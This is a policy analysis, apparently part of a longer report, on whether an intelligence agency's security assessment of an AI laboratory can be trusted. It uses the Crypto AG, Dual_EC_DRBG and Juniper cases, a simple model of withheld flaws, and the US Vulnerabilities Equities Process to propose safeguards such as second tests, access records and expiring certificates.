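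Being part of the same government as the NSA did not protect NIST either. Kostyuk and Landau think NIST's central failure was not expecting the NSA to act as an adversary, even though the two had clashed over standards in the 1990s. NIST therefore had no procedures to guard against this. A laboratory that invites the agency in because it believes they are on the same side would make the same assumption.

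So the differences reduce the danger to American weights considerably. They do much less for the laboratory's foreign users.

### Foreign customers and foreign laboratories

A foreign government that relies on an NSA certificate is in nearly the same position as one of Crypto AG's customers, because the agency that vouches for the security may also want to read that government's secrets. Hickok doubts that foreign governments would accept such a certificate for AI systems. She expects the American approach to alienate allies and encourage them to use models from elsewhere. She also thinks few foreign businesses will want to depend heavily on models that someone could shut off overnight.

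There is some evidence that foreign trust is more resilient than this. Kostyuk and Landau found that almost a decade after the Snowden leaks, NIST was still the main international source of cryptographic standards and no credible alternative had emerged. They attribute much of this to NIST's openness with outside cryptographers, who had been free to attack every candidate to replace DES. But foreign cryptographers can download a NIST cipher and try to break it, whereas they could not examine a classified report on a laboratory's defences. NIST's recovery is therefore weak evidence that foreigners would accept the NSA's word on a laboratory.

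The main reassurance disappears if the laboratory is foreign to the agency assessing it. If the NSA offered to assess a company in another country whose models competed with American ones, it would have less reason to protect the weights and might want to study them. The precedent of Crypto AG would then apply almost in full, and the inspection would also give the NSA a kind of access that Crypto AG never gave its owners. A British laboratory assessed by GCHQ would be in much the same position as an American one assessed by the NSA, but its American customers would be foreign to the agency.

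*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses who should check compliance with treaties. A country under inspection may trust a neutral third party more readily than a rival, which might use the inspection to steal information or tamper with equipment. The neutral party lacks a major state's intelligence capabilities, though other governments could share some intelligence with it. One compromise is a national inspection office that employs citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. A laboratory with customers in many countries faces a similar trade-off, because the assessors who know most about state attacks work for states that carry them out.

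### What withholding would do to a certificate

To illustrate how much withholding matters, suppose that half of all laboratories have a serious flaw and that an assessor finds 80 per cent of these flaws. The assessor fails any laboratory where it reports a flaw and passes the rest. Among 100 laboratories, 50 would have a flaw, and the assessor would find 40 of these and miss 10.

If the agency reports every flaw it finds, it fails 40 laboratories and passes 60. It missed a flaw in 10 of those 60, so a laboratory that passes has a 17 per cent chance of having a flaw. If the agency withholds a quarter of its finds, it fails 30 laboratories and passes 70, of which 20 have a flaw, 10 that it missed and 10 that it withheld.

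| Share of finds withheld | Laboratories that pass | Of these, laboratories with a flaw | Chance of a flaw after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| A quarter | 70 | 20 | 29% |
| Half | 80 | 30 | 38% |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50% |

For other figures, let p be the share of laboratories with a flaw, f the share of flaws that the assessor finds, and w the share of its finds that it withholds. It reports a fraction f(1 − w) of the flaws, so the chance of a flaw after a pass is

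p × [1 − f(1 − w)] ÷ {p × [1 − f(1 − w)] + (1 − p)}.

With p = 0.5, f = 0.8 and w = 0.25, the assessor reports 60 per cent of the flaws. The numerator is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the denominator is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so the answer is 29 per cent.

If the assessor withholds every flaw it finds, a laboratory that passes still has a 50 per cent chance of having a flaw, the same as before the assessment. The certificate is worthless, as the argument from precedent concludes, only in this case. An agency that withholds less may still be more useful than an honest but less skilled assessor. A private company that found half the flaws and reported them all would pass 75 laboratories, of which 25 (33 per cent) would have a flaw. On these figures, the agency's pass would be less informative than the company's only if the agency withheld more than 37.5 per cent of the flaws it found.

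That comparison treats all flaws alike, but someone who fears the agency would worry more about the flaws it knows of and withholds. When the honest company misses a flaw, it gains no way into the laboratory. When the agency withholds a quarter of the flaws it finds, it knows a way into 10 of the 70 laboratories it has passed, or 14 per cent. When it withholds all of them, it knows a way into 40 of the 100. An American laboratory worried about Chinese thieves might sensibly prefer the agency, while a foreign ministry that used the laboratory's models might prefer the company.

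This simplified formula assumes that each laboratory has at most one serious flaw, that the assessor never raises a false alarm, and that no new flaws appear later. It also counts a laboratory with a reported flaw as a failure, although the laboratory would probably repair the flaw and try again. If every such laboratory did this successfully, all 100 would eventually pass. Ten of them would still have a flaw if the assessor reported every flaw it found, 20 if it withheld a quarter of them, and 50 if it withheld them all.

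The formula also assumes that withheld flaws are a random sample, but an agency would keep the most useful ones. If it chose flaws that hardly anyone else could exploit, the 29 per cent would overstate the danger from criminals. The danger from a rival state would depend on whether the agency had judged that state's abilities correctly. The formula omits the risk that a list of withheld flaws could leak, as the NSA's hacking tools did in 2016. Thieves could then use the list to break into several certified laboratories at once. The formula also omits the effect of false assurance, since a laboratory that stopped running its own tests after passing would have more flaws the following year.

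All the inputs are invented. A laboratory could improve the estimates of p and f by recording what successive testers found. The value of w cannot be estimated from Crypto AG or Dual_EC_DRBG, because in both cases the agency helped to create the product rather than reporting on someone else's.

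## Which safeguards would have caught these compromises?

Nobody can estimate in advance how many flaws an agency would withhold, so a laboratory needs safeguards that work even if its assessor is dishonest. The table shows whether each of six safeguards would have prevented each of the three compromises or revealed it to the people who relied on the product. These are judgements based on the history of each case.

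| Safeguard | Crypto AG | Dual_EC_DRBG standard | Juniper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published design with reproducible constants | Probably, but slowly | Yes | Yes for the changed Q, no for the faulty loop |
| Open competition | Probably, once enough outsiders understood ciphers | Very probably | No |
| Independent reimplementation | No | No | Yes for the loop, but for Q only with a separate record of the original |
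| Disclosure of ownership and authorship | Yes, if truthful | Partly | No |
| Several assessors with differing interests | Only if one wanted the customers to be safe | Probably | Perhaps |
| Duty to report every flaw | No | Probably | No |

### Checks on the design and the code

Dual_EC_DRBG was a published design, but NIST kept it for almost eight years after the public warning of 2007. Reproducible constants would have made it unnecessary to act on a warning. If the constant Q had been generated from a public seed, the NSA could not have worked out d, the secret number that relates Q to the other constant, P.

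Publishing Crypto AG's ciphers would have helped its customers more slowly, because few people outside governments could have judged a cipher in 1965. By 1979 one of the company's own engineers could break its leading product, and publication would have let many more people with that skill examine it.

An open competition gives rival designers a reason to attack each other's entries. Dual_EC_DRBG would probably have lost one, because it was slow and biased and came with no explanation of how the constant Q was chosen. But a competition is only a way to choose a design, so it would not have caught Juniper's faulty loop, which was a programming error in one product.

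Independent reimplementation is better at finding errors of that kind. A second team writes its own version of a program from the specification, starts both versions from the same state and compares the results. This would not have exposed the trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG or a weak Crypto AG cipher, because two versions that followed the same flawed design would have produced the same results. At Juniper, however, a version written from the company's description would have passed every number through the second generator, X9.31. The real firewall skipped that step, so the results would have differed from the first block.

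Checkoway and colleagues suggest other ways to find such an error. Testers could trace every random number back to the function that produced it. They could also record which parts of the program run, and this might have shown that the X9.31 step never ran. The researchers also want programmers to write cryptographic code so that a reader can understand each function without studying the rest.

None of this would necessarily have exposed the intruder's Q. A team that copied Q from Juniper's source code after the break-in would have copied the intruder's value. It would have needed a record of the original Q that the intruder could not reach. If Juniper had published its Q in 2008, anyone who extracted the constants from the 2012 software could have spotted the change.

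Some protections work even when nobody detects the compromise. Checkoway and colleagues suggest using separate generators for public numbers and secret keys. They also suggest hashing random numbers before sending them in public, and Edward Felten made a similar suggestion in the review of NIST.

### Making people disclose what they know

Most of Crypto AG's customers would surely have left if they had known who owned the company. But a disclosure rule works only if people obey it, and the CIA and the BND had planned to name Siemens if anyone challenged them. The Swiss police traced the shares to Liechtenstein and got no further. Still, a careful buyer could reasonably have refused to buy cipher machines from the company solely because it failed to identify an owner whom outsiders could check.

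A clearer statement of who wrote Dual_EC_DRBG would have alerted outsiders to the NSA's role. It would have helped the X9 committee less, because its members knew where the generator came from and accepted it anyway. Juniper's customers would have benefited from knowing who asked for the generator and how the company chose Q, but this would not have revealed the intruder.

A duty to report every flaw would have been most useful in the Dual_EC_DRBG case. Several people involved in the standard knew about the possible trapdoor by 2005, a year before NIST published the standard. If the committee had required its members to publish any attack they knew of, outside cryptographers could have objected in time. At Crypto AG the duty would probably have failed, because it would have fallen on the people who had put the flaws there. It probably wouldn't have helped at Juniper either, since nobody there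 is known to have noticed the faulty loop before 2015.

### Two owners who both wanted readable machines

Kjell-Ove Widman, Crypto AG's mathematician, thought joint ownership had kept the CIA and the BND honest, and they did restrain each other to some extent. The BND opposed selling readable machines to its allies and wanted to keep a secure version for them. Widman was also a check himself. Crypto Museum reports that he refused to make readable equipment for a customer if he did not want to.

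Joint ownership was a weak safeguard even where the owners disagreed. The NSA kept removing allies from the list of countries that could buy secure machines. By the late 1980s, its targets among Crypto AG's users included Belgium, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain and Turkey, although the BND still owned half the company. Joint ownership did not protect most other customers, because both owners wanted to read their messages.

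The partners were not always honest with each other either. In the 1980s Turkey wanted to use Aroflex, a secure cipher machine made for NATO, for its diplomatic messages. The NSA, the Dutch intelligence service and the manufacturer Philips supplied a machine that looked like an Aroflex but was a modified version of a weaker commercial model. According to Crypto Museum, Turkey's messages remained readable, but the Germans could no longer read them.

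A second assessor helps only if it wants the flaw repaired. GCHQ could bring great skill to an NSA assessment, but it might share the NSA's interest in reading a foreign ministry's conversations with a chatbot. A private company seems a better choice, though it may be lenient because it wants the laboratory to hire it again. Some companies may now also want flaws left unrepaired. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, reports that a presidential memorandum of 12 August allowed vetted American companies to carry out offensive cyber operations against criminals. A laboratory should ask a private assessor whether it does such work.

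### What NIST changed

NIST revised its procedures after the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, and Kelsey described the main changes in early 2015:

- NIST would name all co-authors as authors, including those from the NSA, and clearly identify anything the NSA had contributed.
- It would consider an algorithm designed by the NSA only after public review and analysis, and would encourage the agency to present its proposals at conferences.
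- It would publish all formal comments on a draft and answer each one in public. People could also send comments outside the official comment periods.
- It would keep better records and hire more cryptographers.

These changes would have made it harder for NIST to overlook the papers on the generator's bias, or for a reader to miss the NSA's involvement. They would not have forced the NSA to explain how it chose Q. NIST was also still working out how to record private comments like Don Johnson's 2004 email about Q, including comments made under confidentiality agreements.

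Federal law requires NIST to consult the NSA, among others, when it develops security standards for government systems. NIST may also seek the NSA's advice on cryptography, but the law does not require it to accept that advice. Kelsey thought the new procedures might help but were mostly "not enough" to prevent another Dual_EC_DRBG. He put more faith in independent expertise, a change in culture, and awareness that insiders might try to weaken a standard.

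An AI laboratory could likewise listen to an agency's advice if its own staff can judge and reject it.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

American officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for hacking operations. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) covers flaws that are "newly discovered and not publicly known". It favours disclosure unless the government has a demonstrable, overriding interest in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

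Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains the procedure set up by the original charter of 2010:

1. The agency that found the flaw describes it to a secretariat and recommends whether to disclose it. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies.
2. Those agencies have five days to say how each choice would affect their offensive or defensive work.
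3. If they cannot agree, a review board votes. Its members include the NSA, the CIA, Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to carry it out. If the board chooses secrecy, it reconsiders each year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or foreign adversaries are exploiting the flaw.

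The board can also disclose the flaw to selected organisations only, or limit how the government uses it. It considers the risk to critical infrastructure and the public, among other things. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, doubts that officials can judge this risk well. She points out that even a manufacturer often cannot tell how many other companies have built its faulty code into their own products.

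Flaws are exempt if an agency buys them under a confidentiality agreement or a foreign government shares them under a memorandum of understanding. Agencies must still report them to the board's chair.

Congress has written only the reporting requirements of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process into law, so a president can change the rest if the administration notifies the intelligence committees. Agencies have also neglected the process. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, said that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed the flaws it held, and not in the way the charter required. The public could not have complained, because the government kept the process secret until 2014.

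The US government still publishes little about the flaws it discloses or withholds. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists 39 flaws disclosed in fiscal year 2023, including ten that officials had previously decided to withhold. The government used to claim that it disclosed more than 90 per cent of the flaws it reviewed. At that rate, 39 disclosures would mean at most four flaws withheld, but outsiders cannot check this because the appendix omits the number withheld. It also omits how many of the 39 the manufacturers fixed, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. By early 2025 this was the only such appendix the government had published, although Congress had required them from 2018.

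In September 2026, Healey and Daniel argued that the process needed to change because AI was finding so many flaws, which suggests that the process was still in force.

### Would the process cover a laboratory's flaws?

The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process would not clearly cover everything an agency found during a voluntary assessment. If a laboratory has not installed a published fix, the flaw is already publicly known and falls outside the process. The charter also excludes misconfigured devices, so it would probably not cover a server that gives too many employees access to the weights. The risk that a foreign service could bribe an employee falls outside the process too, because it is not a technical flaw.

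An unknown flaw in a commercial firewall would fall within the process, but the board would decide whether to tell the firewall's maker, not whether to tell the laboratory. It might keep the flaw secret for a year or more while the laboratory displayed its certificate. The process would best suit an unknown flaw in software that the laboratory had written itself, because the laboratory would then be the maker. The agency might still argue that its confidentiality agreement with the laboratory exempted the flaw. That argument would be weak, because the exemption that Zetter Zero Day describes is for purchases, but the laboratory would be wise to rule it out in writing.

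The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) lets an agency keep a flaw secret under certain conditions, so an agency could follow the process perfectly and still leave a laboratory exposed.

Since July 2026 the government has had another channel for passing on flaws, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the June executive order told the Treasury to create it with the NSA, CISA and others, in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry. The law firm Wiley explains in *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* that the participants coordinate the discovery, disclosure and repair of software flaws that AI models find. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the scheme could help organisations decide what to repair first. A clearinghouse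 can speed up disclosure once an agency has decided to disclose a flaw, but it doesn't settle whether the agency must do so.

### Conditions for a credible assessment

A laboratory could get more protection from a written agreement signed by the agency's director. The agency would promise to report every flaw it found, including flaws in other companies' products, to the laboratory by a fixed date, whatever the VEP board decided about telling anyone else. An outsider could hardly enforce the agreement, but breaking it would clearly be deception rather than a permitted use of discretion.

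The laboratory should keep the agency's full findings and choose its own repairs. Crypto AG's customers accepted repairs that preserved the NSA's access, partly because the company that supplied the faulty machine also supplied the repair. If the agency recommends a product, the laboratory should compare it with at least one from a supplier the agency did not suggest. In its guidance for software suppliers, the NSA recommends third-party coordinators to help handle reports of flaws. Such a coordinator could also hold a copy of the agency's findings in case of a later dispute.

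A second team should repeat part of the test, and the laboratory should choose which part only after the agency has submitted its report. This would help in the earlier illustration, where half of 100 laboratories had a flaw and the agency withheld a quarter of the flaws it found. Seventy laboratories passed, 20 of them with a flaw. Suppose a private team that can find half of all flaws then tests those 70.

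| Second test | Flaws it finds | Laboratories that still pass | Chance of a flaw after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 | 29% |
| Half of the original test | 5 | 65 | 23% |
| All of the original test | 10 | 60 | 17% |

A full second test by a private team would reduce the risk, but not to the level expected if the agency had disclosed every flaw it found. A dishonest agency would tend to withhold the flaws that the private team was least likely to find.

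The laboratory should also limit and record the testers' access, and keep the records itself, since testers could leave things out of their own. If the records show that testers spent a week on a server that they left out of their report, the laboratory can ask why. The laboratory can place a harmless marker file beside the real weights, and testers can retrieve that file, rather than copy the weights, to prove they could have stolen them. User conversations should stay on separate systems unless the test is about them.

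Finally, the assessor should write on the certificate exactly what the team tested and left out, when it did the testing, and against what level of attacker. Turkey's imitation Aroflex shows that a familiar name does not identify what is inside a machine, and even Juniper's certificate named the wrong generator. An AI laboratory's certificate should also lapse after a fixed period or a major change to the laboratory's systems, because an intruder may get in soon after the inspection.

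### What these conditions would cost

Secrecy is the hardest problem. An agency that has to explain every technique to the laboratory may hold back its best ones. The laboratory would then learn how well it resists a weaker attacker than the one it fears. Showing the findings only to staff with security clearances would reduce this problem, but the engineers could be left to guess how to fix the flaws, and foreign customers would see even less.

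There are also few people who can imitate an attack by a leading state, and a second team doubles the demand for them. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that outside assessors would add time and expense to the government's tests of AI models, but thinks this is manageable because the federally funded research centres it proposes using already have the staff and the contracts. They could probably help to test laboratories' security too.

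Publishing the findings too early could help thieves. A ProPublica report on Techdirt's *vulnerabilities* page describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found flaws faster than Microsoft could repair them. In April 2026 alone, Mythos found 90 critical flaws and 141 important ones in SharePoint, which many organisations use to share documents. A laboratory might face a similar backlog after a thorough test. It should receive the details immediately, and the public should get a summary once the repairs are finished. Customers would have to wait for the evidence, and the laboratory might be tempted to delay its release.

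### What would stay hidden

With these conditions in place, a laboratory would have a good chance of catching testers who copied its weights during the assessment, because moving such large files leaves traces in records the testers do not control. It could also detect false assurance by checking whether its staff kept looking for flaws after certification.

Withholding a known flaw would be much harder to detect, because the agency can always say that it missed the flaw. If nobody else finds the flaw, the laboratory has no reason to ask whether the agency withheld it.

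The laboratory also cannot erase what the testers have learned about how its network fits together, which employees have access to the weights and how quickly the defenders react. An agency could use that knowledge years later in an operation with no apparent connection to the assessment.

A recommended component could also be dangerous if the agency knows a mathematical attack that nobody else has discovered. The designers of DES knew an attack method in 1974 that outsiders took about 16 years to publish. Reproducible constants, a second team and complete access records would not have revealed it any sooner. An agency with such an attack could record a foreign ministry's encrypted traffic on its way to the laboratory and read it without accessing the laboratory's systems.
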